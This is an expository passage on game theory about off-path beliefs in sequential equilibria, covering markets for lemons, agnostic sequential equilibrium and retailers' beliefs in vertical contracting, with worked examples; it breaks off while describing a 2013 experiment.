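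In general, let σ and σ′ be two things the proposer might know, and let *s* and *s*′ be two signals the responder might receive. When the beliefs are positive, consistency requires

[μ(σ | *s*) / μ(σ′ | *s*)] ÷ [μ(σ | *s*′) / μ(σ′ | *s*′)] = [*P*(*s* | σ) / *P*(*s* | σ′)] ÷ [*P*(*s*′ | σ) / *P*(*s*′ | σ′)].

The left side compares the responder's odds after the two signals, and the right side compares the signals' likelihood ratios, which depend only on how chance generates the signals. The same equation applies to two responders who see the same offer but receive different signals.

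In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria and Cross-Pair Independence from Common Actions*, Dilmé (2026) builds a general condition from similar comparisons. The condition compares two pairs of histories, possibly in different information sets, after cancelling the actions common to both pairs. Extending this cancellation to larger collections of histories gives a condition equivalent to full consistency.

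### Unused prices in a market for lemons

In a market for lemons, such as the used car market, sellers know more about quality than buyers, so a buyer has to infer quality from the price. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, study how much of the possible gain from trade such a market can lose. In the simplest version of their model, the seller chooses a price from a finite menu or declines to sell, and the buyer accepts or rejects. Each values the item at its quality multiplied by a personal taste factor, which differs between the two.

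An equilibrium may leave many prices unused, but the seller's decision still depends on how the buyer would interpret them. Durvasula and Roughgarden therefore require a single sequence of trembles to generate the buyer's beliefs at every unused price and for every private signal the buyer might have. The trembles can depend on the seller's signal about quality but not on the buyer's signal.

In one example, an item's quality is 1 or 2 with equal probability, taste factors are uniform between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows the quality. In one equilibrium, sellers who value the item at 1 or less ask between 2/3 and 7/6, while those who value it more ask at least about 1.96. The second group all have high-quality items, and many would prefer a lower price that gave them a better chance of selling. But the buyer would take any price between 7/6 and 1.96 as a sign of low quality and refuse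 to pay it, because a low-quality item is worth at most 1 to any buyer.

This belief is consistent because the trembles of sellers with high-quality items can vanish faster than those of sellers with low-quality items. The average gain from trade is 1/6, compared with 1/4 if they traded whenever the buyer valued the item more than the seller did.

The loss can be much larger in a second example, where quality is uniform between 0 and 1, taste factors are uniform between 1/2 and 1, and the seller learns only whether the quality is above or below some threshold *c*. In one equilibrium, the buyer assumes that any seller who names a price has received the bad signal, so sellers with the good signal cannot get an acceptable price and do not sell. The average gain from trade is then *c*²/32, compared with a possible 1/24. If *c* is 0.1, this is less than 1% of the possible gain.

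Durvasula and Roughgarden's main result shows that, under fairly general conditions, losses on this scale can occur only if the seller's worst signal is rare. Let *b* be the probability of that signal, and suppose the buyer has no private information about quality. Then every sequential equilibrium achieves at least a fraction

*b*² / (4*e*)

of the possible gains from trade, where *e* is about 2.718, in the limit as the price menu becomes fine. The result assumes that the taste factors have a log-concave density, as uniform, normal and exponential distributions do, and that quality is no more spread out than an exponential variable with the same mean. The second example satisfies these conditions, with *b* equal to *c*, and its losses show that the guarantee has to shrink with the square of *b*.

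The proof relies on the two-step form of beliefs. At any price, the buyer's estimate of quality is an average of the estimates that the seller's possible signals would justify, so it cannot be lower than *d*, the expected quality after the worst signal. A seller who has received the worst signal can therefore sell to any buyer who would pay the price for an item of quality *d*. By choosing the best price to offer these buyers, the seller secures at least 1/*e* of the gains available in a market where everyone knows that the quality is *d*.

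One factor of *b* appears because this argument uses only the profits of sellers with the worst signal. The other appears because *d* may be very low when that signal is rare, although *d* must be at least *b*/4 times the average quality.

Without a lower limit on the buyer's estimate, there would be no guarantee. In the second example, the buyer could take every price as a sign that the quality was close to zero, and there would be a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium with no trade.

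If the buyer also has a private signal, acceptance is also evidence that the item is worth more than the seller thought. The guarantee then also shrinks in proportion to the probability of the buyer's most optimistic signal. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove the same bound for markets where the buyer names the price.

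## Why many equilibria differ only in off-path beliefs

A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs, so two equilibria count as different if they differ in a single belief, even one that never affects what any player does. Consistency often allows a range of beliefs after an unexpected move. Many games therefore have infinitely many sequential equilibria but only a few distinct patterns of play.

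### All the equilibria of the hidden-quality offer

The equilibria of the hidden-quality offer can differ in their beliefs, their off-path actions or their outcomes. The complete solution describes them by *p*, the responder's belief that an offer is good, and *y*, the probability that the responder accepts it. In "stay out, reject", only *p* varies, anywhere from 0 to 1/2. When *p* is exactly 1/2, *y* can vary too, up to 2/3, but the outcome is the same because the proposer stays out. Only "offer G, accept" has a different outcome.

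If we plot *p* on the horizontal axis and *y* on the vertical axis, the equilibria in which the proposer stays out form a bent line from (0, 0) to (1/2, 0) and then straight up to (1/2, 2/3). "Offer G, accept" is a separate point at (1, 1). Someone who watched the game many times could tell whether the players were at the point or on the line, but not where on the line they were.

Moving up the vertical part of the line affects the proposer's incentives. A good offer would bring the proposer 3*y*, which rises from 0 at the bottom to 2 at the top, where the proposer is indifferent between making the offer and staying out. On the horizontal part, changing the belief does not affect the proposer's incentives. It changes only the responder's expected loss from accepting, which shrinks as *p* approaches 1/2.

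### Why a range of beliefs usually works

Beliefs enter the conditions for equilibrium through inequalities. Suppose that a player plans to choose action *c* at information set *H*. If we hold the strategies fixed, the belief μ supports that plan when, for every alternative action *a*,

Σ μ(*x*) [*u*(*c* | *x*) − *u*(*a* | *x*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the nodes in *H*, and *u*(*c* | *x*) is the player's expected payoff from choosing *c* at node *x*. The terms in square brackets are fixed numbers, so each condition is linear in the belief. The beliefs that meet all of them form a flat-sided region. If *c* is strictly better than every alternative at some belief, it is also better at all nearby beliefs.

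A player who randomises must be indifferent, so the inequality that restricts the player's belief becomes an equation. With two nodes, this can fix the belief completely, as it does when *p* is 1/2, but with three nodes it usually leaves a line of possible beliefs.

Off-path actions can also vary between equilibria. When a player randomises on the equilibrium path, the probabilities often have to keep another player exactly indifferent, but off the path they only have to make a deviation unattractive. In the hidden-quality offer, this requires 3*y* ≤ 2, which allows a range of acceptance probabilities.

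Consistency can narrow these ranges by linking beliefs to one another, but it rarely reduces them to a single point. In the game where player 5 learns that two of four players chose L, a belief about the six possible pairs has five degrees of freedom, and the consistency equations remove only two.

Small changes in payoffs do not remove the ranges either. If accepting a bad offer lowered the responder's payoff by 0.9 instead of 1, "stay out, reject" would be an equilibrium for any *p* up to about 0.47.

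### Infinitely many equilibria, finitely many outcomes

Kreps and Wilson proved that for almost all payoffs, the set of sequential equilibrium outcomes is finite. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, state the corresponding result for Nash equilibria, which include all sequential equilibria. The game must be finite and have perfect recall. The tree and the chance probabilities are fixed, while each player's payoff at each terminal node (end point of the game) can vary independently.

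The rough reason is that the outcome depends only on the probabilities of actions on the path. Where players randomise there, their indifference conditions give equations for those probabilities, and for typical payoffs the solutions are isolated. The inequalities off the path allow many beliefs and plans, but these do not change the outcome.

Blume and Zame credit Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens with showing that the Nash equilibria of any finite game form finitely many connected components. Outcomes change continuously with strategies, so if only finitely many equilibrium outcomes are possible, all equilibria in a component have the same outcome. Govindan and Wilson therefore treat a connected set of equilibria as a single solution. In a game with generic payoffs, each solution has one outcome, so there is no need to choose among the beliefs that support it.

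The result can fail when two payoffs are tied. Suppose that staying out paid the proposer 3, the same as an accepted good offer. If the responder would accept, the proposer could mix between G and staying out in any proportion, and each proportion would give a different outcome. If staying out paid 2.99, there would be two outcomes, and if it paid 3.01, there would be only one, because the proposer would always stay out.

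The original hidden-quality offer also has ties after a rejection, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a finite number of outcomes, although the full solution shows there are only two.

Ties like this are natural when several paths through the game lead to the same practical result. Letting payoffs vary across results instead of terminal nodes does not always avoid the problem. Govindan and McLennan (2001), in *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms*, found a counterexample with three or more players, where the equilibria can produce infinitely many probability distributions over results even when the payoffs over those results are generic.

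### Can an experiment reveal an off-path belief?

Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, uses a game between Ann and Bob to examine whether any evidence could distinguish two equilibria that differ only in an off-path belief. Ann can stay out or enter. If she stays out, both get 2. If she enters, each chooses B or S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose S, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If their choices differ, both get 0.

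In one equilibrium, Ann stays out because both of them would choose S after entry. Suppose an experimenter wants to check that Bob would expect Ann to choose S if she entered. There are several ways to try:

- The experimenter could offer Bob a bet on Ann's choice after she enters. But she never enters.
- The experimenter could find out Bob's initial probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. But Bob gives entry a probability of zero.
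- The experimenter could offer the bet at the start and cancel it if Ann stays out. Bob would choose between a sure payment of slightly less than 1 and a payment of 1 if Ann chooses S. But Bob is certain that the experimenter will cancel the bet, so either choice is optimal.
- The experimenter could change the game so that entry sometimes happens. But this might change the belief. In the original game, Ann gives up a sure 2 by entering, which suggests that she hopes to get 3 and will choose B. If she has to enter, her entry no longer suggests anything.

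In a 2020 draft of the paper, Siniscalchi concludes that the joint assumption of sequential rationality and a particular off-path belief may be "intrinsically untestable", even in a simple laboratory game. The hidden-quality offer has the same problem. To test whether the responder's belief that an offer would be good is 0.2 or 0.4, an experimenter could let the responder choose between a payment of 0.3 if an offer arrives and a payment of 1 if a good offer arrives. But a responder who is certain that no offer will arrive expects neither payment, and so has no reason to choose carefully.

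Siniscalchi solves this by assuming a stronger form of rationality, called structural rationality. A player's plan must be optimal from the start of the game against some sequence of beliefs. These beliefs give each of the player's information sets a positive probability, however small, and converge to the beliefs the player actually holds. Bob then sees a tiny chance that the bet will count, so he has a strict reason to choose according to his belief.

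The experiment that goes with this assumption has two stages. Each player first reports a complete strategy and chooses a bet. The experimenter then selects one player at random to play the game and carries out the others' reported strategies. The selected player has an equal chance of receiving the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus for acting as reported.

Siniscalchi proves that a structurally rational player's bet shows whether their belief is above or below the level set by the sure payment, provided the procedure does not change what players believe about one another's strategies. It is less clear whether the procedure would work on real people, because the incentive weakens as the surprise seems less likely to them.

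### When the belief supports the outcome

An off-path belief can matter to the equilibrium even if nobody can observe it. As Siniscalchi notes, concepts such as sequential equilibrium are meant to ensure that credible threats sustain equilibrium play. We need to know both what a player would do after a deviation and why that would be optimal. In the hidden-quality offer, the threat of rejection keeps the proposer out, and a belief of 1/2 or less makes the threat credible.

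If *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, nobody's behaviour changes, but if it rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the responder should accept, the proposer should offer G, and both get a higher payoff. The belief therefore matters only in whether it is above or below 1/2. A single unexpected offer could reveal which it is, but in equilibrium the proposer never makes one.

The exact belief can also affect whether an equilibrium survives a change in payoffs. If accepting a good offer gave the responder 2 instead of 1, rejecting would be optimal only for *p* up to 1/3, so a belief of 0.2 would still support rejection but 0.4 would not. One proposed way to choose between equilibria is to favour the one supported by the largest set of beliefs.

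### Requiring the plan to work for every consistent belief

Milchtaich objects to the freedom to choose whichever off-path belief supports an equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies are self-enforcing because no player gains by departing from them, but off-path beliefs have no similar justification. They are not conventions either, because play never reaches the points where they would apply. If an equilibrium is meant as advice to the players, a responder could reasonably ask why they should believe that an unexpected offer is bad.

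Milchtaich's alternative is agnostic sequential equilibrium. It uses the minimal sets of unexpected actions that could explain how play reached an information set. Let *A* be a minimal set for information set *H*, where player *i* moves. Write σ[*A*] for the strategies σ after changing them so that every action in *A* is certain. Write σ[*A*, *a*] for the same strategies with player *i* also choosing *a* at *H*. Then σ is an agnostic sequential equilibrium if

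*u*ᵢ(σ[*A*]) ≥ *u*ᵢ(σ[*A*, *a*])

for every player, information set, minimal set and action. If σ reaches *H* with positive probability, the only minimal set is the empty one, and the condition is ordinary optimality. The definition compares one action at a time, but Milchtaich proves that this also rules out gains from changing a whole plan.

The definition does not use beliefs, but each minimal set determines a belief by Bayes' rule. These beliefs also satisfy Kreps and Ramey's structural consistency, which some consistent beliefs fail. Milchtaich's main theorem is that σ is an agnostic sequential equilibrium exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium with *every* belief system consistent with it. The proof uses the earlier results that the belief from each minimal set is consistent and that every consistent belief at an information set is a weighted average of these beliefs. A plan that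 is optimal under every consistent belief is therefore optimal under the belief from each minimal set. Conversely, because expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, a plan that is optimal under each of these beliefs is optimal under any weighted average of them.

This makes the concept easier to check than ordinary consistency. In the game with player 5, we need to consider only the six beliefs that assign probability 1 to a single pair. An action that is optimal under all six is optimal under every average of them, so we do not need to work out which averages are consistent.

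In the hidden-quality offer, if the proposer's strategy is to stay out, an offer has two minimal explanations. Either the proposer chose G, which gives *p* = 1, or B, which gives *p* = 0. The only optimal reply is to accept in the first case and to reject in the second. No acceptance probability is optimal in both, so every equilibrium on the bent line fails. "Offer G, accept" passes because the offer is expected and Bayes' rule gives *p* = 1. It is the game's only agnostic sequential equilibrium. This argument does not rely on the fact that a bad offer is always worse for the proposer than staying out.

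An agnostic responder still considers what the proposer could have known. In the version where chance sets the quality and neither player learns it, the only minimal explanation for an unexpected offer is that the proposer made it, so the responder keeps the prior belief and accepts.

Agnostic equilibrium is neither stronger nor weaker than Selten's perfect equilibrium. "Stay out, reject" is perfect in the original game but not agnostic. If staying out instead pays the proposer 3, "Offer G, accept" is agnostic but not perfect, because the slightest chance of a mistaken rejection would make staying out better. Milchtaich makes both points with a very similar game.

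### Why there may be no such equilibrium

Suppose staying out pays the proposer 4. No offer can bring more than 3, so the proposer should stay out whatever the responder plans to do. The responder's information set is then off-path in every equilibrium, and again no single reply is optimal after both G and B. The game has no agnostic sequential equilibrium, although the outcome is obvious.

In all sequential equilibria of Selten's horse, players 1 and 2 choose C and *c*, so player 3 never moves. If player 3 did have to move, either D by player 1 or *d* by player 2 would explain it. Player 3's only optimal reply is L after D and R after *d*.

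Milchtaich's remedy is to let a solution leave some actions unspecified. A solution is then a set of strategies for each player. For each excluded strategy, there must be an included one that does at least as well from each of that player's information sets onward. This must hold against every combination of the other players' included strategies and under every minimal explanation. Milchtaich calls such a solution an agnostic sequential polyequilibrium.

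A polyequilibrium always exists, because the solution that includes every strategy has no exclusions to justify. But a polyequilibrium predicts only what all its members have in common, so that solution predicts nothing. When staying out pays 4, there is a polyequilibrium in which the proposer stays out and the responder may use any strategy. It determines the outcome without specifying the responder's reply, which doesn't matter.

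In the original game, where the proposer gets 2 by staying out, no polyequilibrium predicts that outcome. To exclude good offers, the solution would have to exclude every plan that accepts them more than two thirds of the time. But no remaining plan would do as well against a good offer as accepting it. The same reasoning applies to the usual outcome of Selten's horse. A polyequilibrium can therefore leave an off-path action open only when the outcome does not depend on it.

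Milchtaich also gives an example in which the concept reduces a continuum of payoffs to a single payoff. A dollar is in either a blue box or a yellow box, with equal probability. The proposer knows which and offers to sell the information at some price. The responder can pay and open the right box, or refuse and either choose a box or toss a coin.

In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the proposer can get any payoff from 0 to 1/2. For example, the proposer might ask for 0.1 because the responder would believe that any other, unexpected price means the dollar is in the blue box, and so would refuse that price and open the blue box.

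An agnostic responder cannot rule out paying a price such as 0.3. The proposer who asked for it might have known that the dollar was in the yellow box or that it was in the blue box. Paying leaves the responder with 0.7 in either case. If the responder refuses, opening either box yields nothing in one of the two cases, and choosing by coin toss is worth only 0.5 in both. No way of refusing does at least as well as paying in both cases, and the same is true for any price below 1/2. The only polyequilibrium payoff for the proposer is 1/2.

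### The cost of considering every explanation

Milchtaich describes the principle behind minimal sets as simple but crude, because it ignores the players' interests. For example, suppose we swap the proposer's payoffs in the hidden-quality offer, so that the proposer gets 3 from an accepted bad offer, 1 from an accepted good one, and still 2 from staying out. Making a good offer is now always worse for the proposer than staying out, while making a bad one would be tempting if the responder might accept it. Staying out is the only Nash equilibrium outcome, and it seems sensible for the responder to reject any offer.

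But "stay out, reject" is still not agnostic, because rejection is wrong if the offer is good. No polyequilibrium predicts staying out either. If we discard the explanation that the proposer made a good offer, because doing so could never have benefited the proposer, only *p* = 0 remains. "Stay out, reject" then becomes an agnostic sequential equilibrium.

Restricting beliefs can therefore remove sequential equilibria, because each needs at least one acceptable belief to support it, but it can only add agnostic equilibria, because they must hold under every acceptable belief and the restriction leaves fewer of them. Milchtaich finds the restriction especially useful in Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers use schooling to signal their ability to employers. Without it, the model has no agnostic equilibrium in which workers of high and low ability choose the same schooling,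 because an employer might take any unexpected level of schooling as a sign of high ability.

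## Private offers to several responders

In the hidden-quality offer, the responder does not know the quality of its offer. When a proposer makes private offers to several responders, each sees its own offer in full but not the others' offers, which can matter just as much. A shop deciding how much to order from a supplier wants to know how much a rival shop will order from the same supplier, which depends on the rival's price. If the supplier unexpectedly changes its offer to one shop, that shop has to guess whether the rival's offer has changed too.

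### A supplier with two prices

Eguia, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2018), in *Equilibrium Selection in Sequential Games with Imperfect Information*, illustrate the problem with a supplier (the proposer) and two retailers (the responders). The supplier privately offers each retailer either a low price of 7 per unit or a high price *h*, which is a fixed number between 15 and 20. Each retailer then buys up to three units to resell. The price consumers pay depends on how many units the two retailers buy in total:

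| Units on the market | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price | 21 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 6 |

The supplier has no costs. Among the equilibria without randomisation, two treat the retailers alike:

- In the low-price equilibrium, the supplier offers 7 to both retailers and each buys two units. A retailer who received the high price would buy nothing.
- In the high-price equilibrium, the supplier offers *h* to both retailers and each buys one unit. A retailer who received the low price would buy two units.

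The supplier earns 28 in the low-price equilibrium and 2*h*, which is more than 30, in the high-price one. In the low-price equilibrium, it cannot gain by raising a price, because the retailer would refuse to buy. In the high-price equilibrium, it would gain if it could sell three units to one retailer at the low price, since 21 is more than *h*. But the retailer would buy only two, which brings in 14, less than *h*.

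Whether these responses are optimal depends on ω, the probability that a surprised retailer gives to the other retailer having received the high price. Take the low-price equilibrium first. The other retailer would buy nothing at the high price and two units at the low one, so a retailer who bought one unit at *h* could resell it for 21 or 15 respectively. Refusing is better if

ω(21 − *h*) + (1 − ω)(15 − *h*) ≤ 0, or ω ≤ (*h* − 15)/6.

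Ruling out a purchase of two units requires only that ω ≤ (*h* − 14)/6, which is a weaker condition.

In the high-price equilibrium, the other retailer would buy one unit at the high price and two at the low one. A retailer who unexpectedly received the low price would earn 16 or 14 from buying two units, and 21 or 9 from buying three. Two units are at least as good as three if

16ω + 14(1 − ω) ≥ 21ω + 9(1 − ω), or ω ≤ 1/2.

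### Passive, symmetric and wary beliefs

McAfee and Schwartz (1994), in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*, proposed three beliefs that a retailer might hold after a surprising offer:

- **Passive beliefs:** the other retailer received its equilibrium offer.
- **Symmetric beliefs:** the other retailer received the same surprising offer.
- **Wary beliefs:** the other retailer received whatever offer is best for the supplier, given the surprising one.

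In the two-price game, passive beliefs support only the low-price equilibrium, and symmetric beliefs support only the high-price one. Wary beliefs are the same as passive beliefs here, because a supplier that surprises one retailer still does best to make the other the equilibrium offer. In the low-price equilibrium that offer is 7, since the other retailer would refuse *h*. In the high-price equilibrium it is *h*, since *h* is more than 14.

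The case for passive beliefs is strongest when the supplier sells fixed quantities. Suppose a supplier with no costs offers each of two retailers a quantity for a fixed fee. The consumer price is 1 minus the total quantity. Total profit is highest when each retailer sells 1/4. The price is then 1/2, and each retailer will pay up to 1/8.

With passive beliefs, the supplier can earn more by secretly offering one retailer a quantity of 3/8. That retailer expects a price of 1 − 3/8 − 1/4 = 3/8 and will pay up to 9/64, which is 1/64 more than before. The other retailer has agreed to pay 1/8 for goods now worth only 3/32, so it loses 1/32. McAfee and Schwartz call this opportunism and show that clauses forbidding discrimination between retailers generally do not prevent it.

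The temptation disappears only when each retailer sells 1/3, the Cournot quantity, at which each retailer's amount is the most profitable response to the other's. The supplier's income then falls from 1/4 to 2/9. With symmetric beliefs, a retailer offered 3/8 would expect a price of only 1/4 and pay at most 3/32, so the supplier could keep the monopoly profit of 1/4.

Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole argued that passive beliefs are natural in this setting. The fee a retailer will pay depends on the offer it receives and its beliefs about its rival's offer, not on its rival's actual offer, so a supplier that changes one offer has no reason to change the other. Rey and Vergé (2003), in *Bilateral Control with Vertical Contracts*, prove that wary and passive beliefs coincide when retailers compete in quantities and never see each other's contracts.

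The argument fails when retailers compete by setting prices, because the supplier's sales to each retailer then depend on both contracts. In Rey and Vergé's model, each retailer pays a fixed fee plus a wholesale price for each unit. In their linear example, retailer *i* can charge 1 − *q*ᵢ − β*q*ⱼ when the retailers sell *q*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ, where β runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for perfect substitutes. With passive beliefs, the only possible equilibrium has both wholesale prices equal to the supplier's cost per unit. If the supplier raises one wholesale price by δ and the other by η, its profit changes by

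(βδη − δ²/4 − η²/4) / (1 − β²).

Raising only one price lowers the supplier's profit. But a supplier that has raised one price by δ does best to raise the other by 2βδ, because some of the customers who leave each retailer go to the other, where the supplier now earns a margin. A retailer who sees a surprisingly high wholesale price would therefore be wrong to assume that the other retailer's price has not changed. If β is above 1/2, raising both prices equally is profitable, so there is no equilibrium with passive beliefs. With *n* retailers, this limit on β is 1/*n*.

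With wary beliefs, the linear model does have an equilibrium. A retailer facing a surprisingly high wholesale price infers that its rival's price is high too, so it will pay a larger fee than it would with passive beliefs. This encourages the supplier to keep wholesale prices up, though consumer prices remain below the monopoly level.

Passive and wary beliefs sometimes lead to the same main results, as in Gaudin's *Vertical Relations, Opportunism, and Welfare*, which studies contracts with a per-unit price but no fixed fee. In that setting, secrecy worsens market distortions if and only if the retailers' actions are strategic complements, meaning that when one does more, the other wants to do more too.

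Symmetric beliefs make sense if the supplier has a single price list, so that any change applies to every retailer. Without one, a supplier that wants to give one retailer a special deal has no reason to give it to the other. McAfee and Schwartz themselves found these beliefs "not very compelling". Symmetric beliefs can even be impossible. If a supplier has only four units in stock and offers three to one retailer, it cannot have offered three to the other.

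Eguia and colleagues show that symmetric beliefs can also eliminate every equilibrium without randomisation. Suppose a proposer can offer A or B to each of two responders. The responders most prefer that both accept A, then that both accept B. The proposer most prefers that one accepts A and the other B, then that both accept A. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to accept A. Symmetric beliefs rule this out because a responder who unexpectedly received B would think the other had received it too, and would accept. The proposer could then get its favourite outcome by offering B to just one of them.

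A retailer with passive beliefs treats a surprise offer as a mistake, while one with wary beliefs treats it as deliberate and takes the supplier's incentives into account. Eguia and colleagues object that wary beliefs do not explain why a supplier who chooses its other offers carefully would have departed from equilibrium. Wary beliefs are also harder to work out, because each retailer must consider how the other reasons about its own offer.

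### How the game tree decides

Whether Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition allows each of these beliefs depends on how the game tree represents the supplier's decision. The condition does not favour any of them in itself. In the low-price equilibrium of the two-price game, for example, the high price is the unexpected offer.

Suppose first that the supplier chooses both offers in a single move. Let *a* be the tremble on offering the high price only to retailer 1, *b* the tremble on offering it only to retailer 2, and *d* the tremble on offering it to both. If retailer 1 sees the high price, it assigns probability *d*/(*a* + *d*) to retailer 2 having received it too. Retailer 2's corresponding belief is *d*/(*b* + *d*). The three trembles can shrink at any relative speeds, so any pair of beliefs is consistent. Both retailers hold passive beliefs if *d* vanishes faster than *a* and *b*,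 and symmetric beliefs if it vanishes more slowly.

With more possible offers, the retailers' beliefs are no longer independent of each other. Suppose there are two surprising offers, *y* and *z*, and write *t*(*y*, *z*) for the tremble on offering *y* to retailer 1 and *z* to retailer 2. We can calculate the ratio

*t*(*y*, *y*) *t*(*z*, *z*) / [*t*(*y*, *z*) *t*(*z*, *y*)]

from retailer 1's odds after *y* and *z*, or from retailer 2's, and the answers must agree. If retailer 1 always believes that the two offers match, retailer 2 cannot believe that whoever receives *y* has a rival who received *z*, and the reverse. Any belief is still possible for one retailer after one surprising offer.

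Now suppose the supplier has two sales agents, one for each retailer, and neither agent sees the other's offer. They offer the high price by mistake with probabilities *t*₁ and *t*₂. If retailer 1 sees the high price, its belief that retailer 2 received it too is

*t*₁*t*₂ / [*t*₁*t*₂ + *t*₁(1 − *t*₂)] = *t*₂,

which goes to zero. Because trembles are independent across information sets, only passive beliefs are consistent. The high-price equilibrium then fails. A retailer who unexpectedly received the low price would be sure that its rival still had the high price, so it would buy three units, and its agent would gain by making the offer.

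Finally, suppose a single supplier makes the offer to retailer 1 first and remembers it when choosing the offer to retailer 2. Let *t* be the probability that it offers retailer 1 the high price by mistake, and *r* the probability that it then offers retailer 2 the high price as well. Retailer 1's belief that retailer 2 also received the high price is

*tr* / [*tr* + *t*(1 − *r*)] = *r*.

Consistency requires this belief to converge to what the supplier's strategy prescribes after a high offer to retailer 1, and sequential rationality requires that continuation to be optimal. Retailer 1 must therefore hold the wary belief. Consistency alone could not produce this belief because it does not depend on payoffs.

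Retailer 2's belief is a different matter. Let *e* be the probability that the supplier offers retailer 2 the high price by mistake after making the planned offer to retailer 1. If retailer 2 sees the high price, its belief that retailer 1 received it too is

*tr* / [*tr* + (1 − *t*)*e*].

If *t* and *r* both equal ε, this goes to 0 when *e* is ε, to 1/2 when *e* is ε², and to 1 when *e* is ε³. Retailer 2 can therefore hold any belief. Reversing the order of the offers would force retailer 2 to hold the wary belief but leave retailer 1 free, so neither order forces both retailers to hold it.

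### Reordering the offers

It seems arbitrary for the answer to depend on which offer comes first, since the supplier learns nothing between making them. *Signaling Private Choices* (In and Wright, 2018) proposes that a solution should stay the same under a particular reordering of the proposer's moves. The paper studies games in which the proposer, not nature, chooses the features that responders cannot see, such as quality, capacity, investment or the terms of another contract.

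With two private offers, the solution must hold both in the tree where retailer 1 receives the first offer and in the tree where retailer 2 does. In each tree, the retailer who receives the first offer must hold the wary belief, so a solution that holds in both trees requires both retailers to hold it. The high-price equilibrium fails this test. After offering retailer 1 the low price, the supplier would still want to offer retailer 2 the high price, so retailer 1 should buy three units.

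Because the retailers are identical, either tree alone would eliminate this equilibrium. If retailer 1 has room for only two units, however, it can no longer make a secret low offer profitable by buying three, so only retailer 2's beliefs matter. The high-price equilibrium then survives if the offer to retailer 1 comes first, because retailer 2 can believe that both retailers were offered the low price. It fails if the offer to retailer 2 comes first.

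According to Eguia and colleagues, reordering invariance selects the same equilibrium as wary beliefs and Myerson's proper equilibrium in contracting games with one proposer and two responders. Proper equilibrium assumes that players are much less likely to make mistakes that lower their payoffs more. In and Wright also apply reordering invariance to loss-leader pricing, advertising and corporate financing. They show that in one class of these games, a proposer's hidden choice can still have some commitment value, and the proposer must exaggerate the actions that responders do see.

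### When offers can leak

The trembles so far are devices for generating beliefs, and they vanish in the limit. In *Partial Secrecy in Vertical Contracting*, Do and Miklos-Thal (2023) instead assume that the supplier makes real mistakes. It chooses a target quantity for each retailer, but the quantity it offers differs from the target by an independent random error. Each retailer also sees a noisy signal of the other's quantity before deciding whether to accept. Any quantity can occur, so Bayes' rule applies to every offer.

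A retailer's estimate of its rival's quantity is a weighted average of the expected equilibrium quantity, with weight λ, and the signal, with weight 1 − λ. If the supplier's errors have variance σ² and the noise in the signal has variance *s*², then

λ = *s*² / (*s*² + σ²).

Do and Miklos-Thal use λ to measure the degree of secrecy. When the signal is very noisy compared with the supplier's errors, λ is close to 1 and the retailers hold nearly passive beliefs.

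Suppose the consumer price is again 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs the supplier *c*. If both targets are *q*, a small increase in one retailer's target raises the supplier's profit from that retailer at the rate 1 − *c* − 3*q*. It also lowers the fee that the other retailer will pay at the rate (1 − λ)*q*, because some of the news leaks. The two effects balance when

*q* = (1 − *c*) / (4 − λ).

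This gives the monopoly quantity, (1 − *c*)/4, when λ is 0 and the Cournot quantity, (1 − *c*)/3, when λ is 1. More secrecy raises output and lowers prices. It has the same effect when the supplier alternates between the two retailers over time, although output is then above the monopoly level even with public offers. Do and Miklos-Thal conclude that secrecy increases both a supplier's incentive to merge with a retailer and the harm such a merger would do to competition.

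This foundation for passive beliefs depends on the errors being independent, as they are with two sales agents. If the supplier had miscounted its stock, it might offer both retailers too much. With no leaks and a correlation of ρ between the errors, a retailer whose offer was one unit above target would expect its rival's to be ρ units above target, so beliefs are passive when ρ = 0 and symmetric when ρ = 1.

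### Choosing the equilibrium with the most supporting beliefs

Eguia and colleagues doubt that any one of these beliefs is right for every game. They point out that the usual refinements for signalling games, such as the intuitive criterion, do not help here because the retailers are unsure about the supplier's actions, not its type. They propose treating all off-path beliefs as equally likely and predicting the play supported by the largest set of beliefs.

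In the two-price game, the prediction depends on the high price *h*:

| | *h* = 15.3 | *h* = 19.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that support the low-price equilibrium | ω from 0 to 0.05 | ω from 0 to 0.8 |
| Beliefs that support the high-price equilibrium | ω from 0 to 0.5 | ω from 0 to 0.5 |
| Equilibrium with more support | High-price | Low-price |

The prediction switches at *h* = 18. The rule measures pairs of beliefs, one for each retailer, so strictly we should square the lengths of these ranges, but squaring does not change the ranking. Passive, symmetric and wary beliefs give the same predictions for every *h* between 15 and 20.

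The rule is much less demanding than Milchtaich's agnostic equilibrium, in which a plan must be optimal for every consistent belief. If the supplier chooses both offers in a single move, neither equilibrium meets that standard, because both fail when ω is 1.

The rule always selects at least one equilibrium in a finite game that has a sequential equilibrium without randomisation. But its formal definition counts only beliefs that belong to a sequential equilibrium. When there are two or more surprising offers, consistency imposes an exact equation on the retailers' beliefs. The beliefs that satisfy it have zero volume, like a surface inside a solid, so every equilibrium scores zero. To rank the equilibria, we would have to count inconsistent beliefs as well.

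The ranking can still depend on irrelevant details. Eguia and colleagues acknowledge that adding a duplicate of an existing strategy can change the prediction. Suppose *h* is 19, so that 44% of belief pairs support the low-price equilibrium and 25% support the high-price equilibrium. If the supplier can word the high offer in two equivalent ways, the low-price equilibrium requires a favourable belief after each wording, and its share falls to about 4%. The high-price equilibrium's share remains at least 6%, so it becomes the prediction.

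### Testing the rule

Eguia and colleagues tested the rule at the University of Bonn in March 2013 with 144 participants. Each played 50 rounds as a supplier or a retailer, in a new group of three each time. Retailers could buy zero or one unit at the high price, and zero, two or three units at the low price. This left only two patterns of equilibrium play without randomisation, one with low prices and one with high prices.

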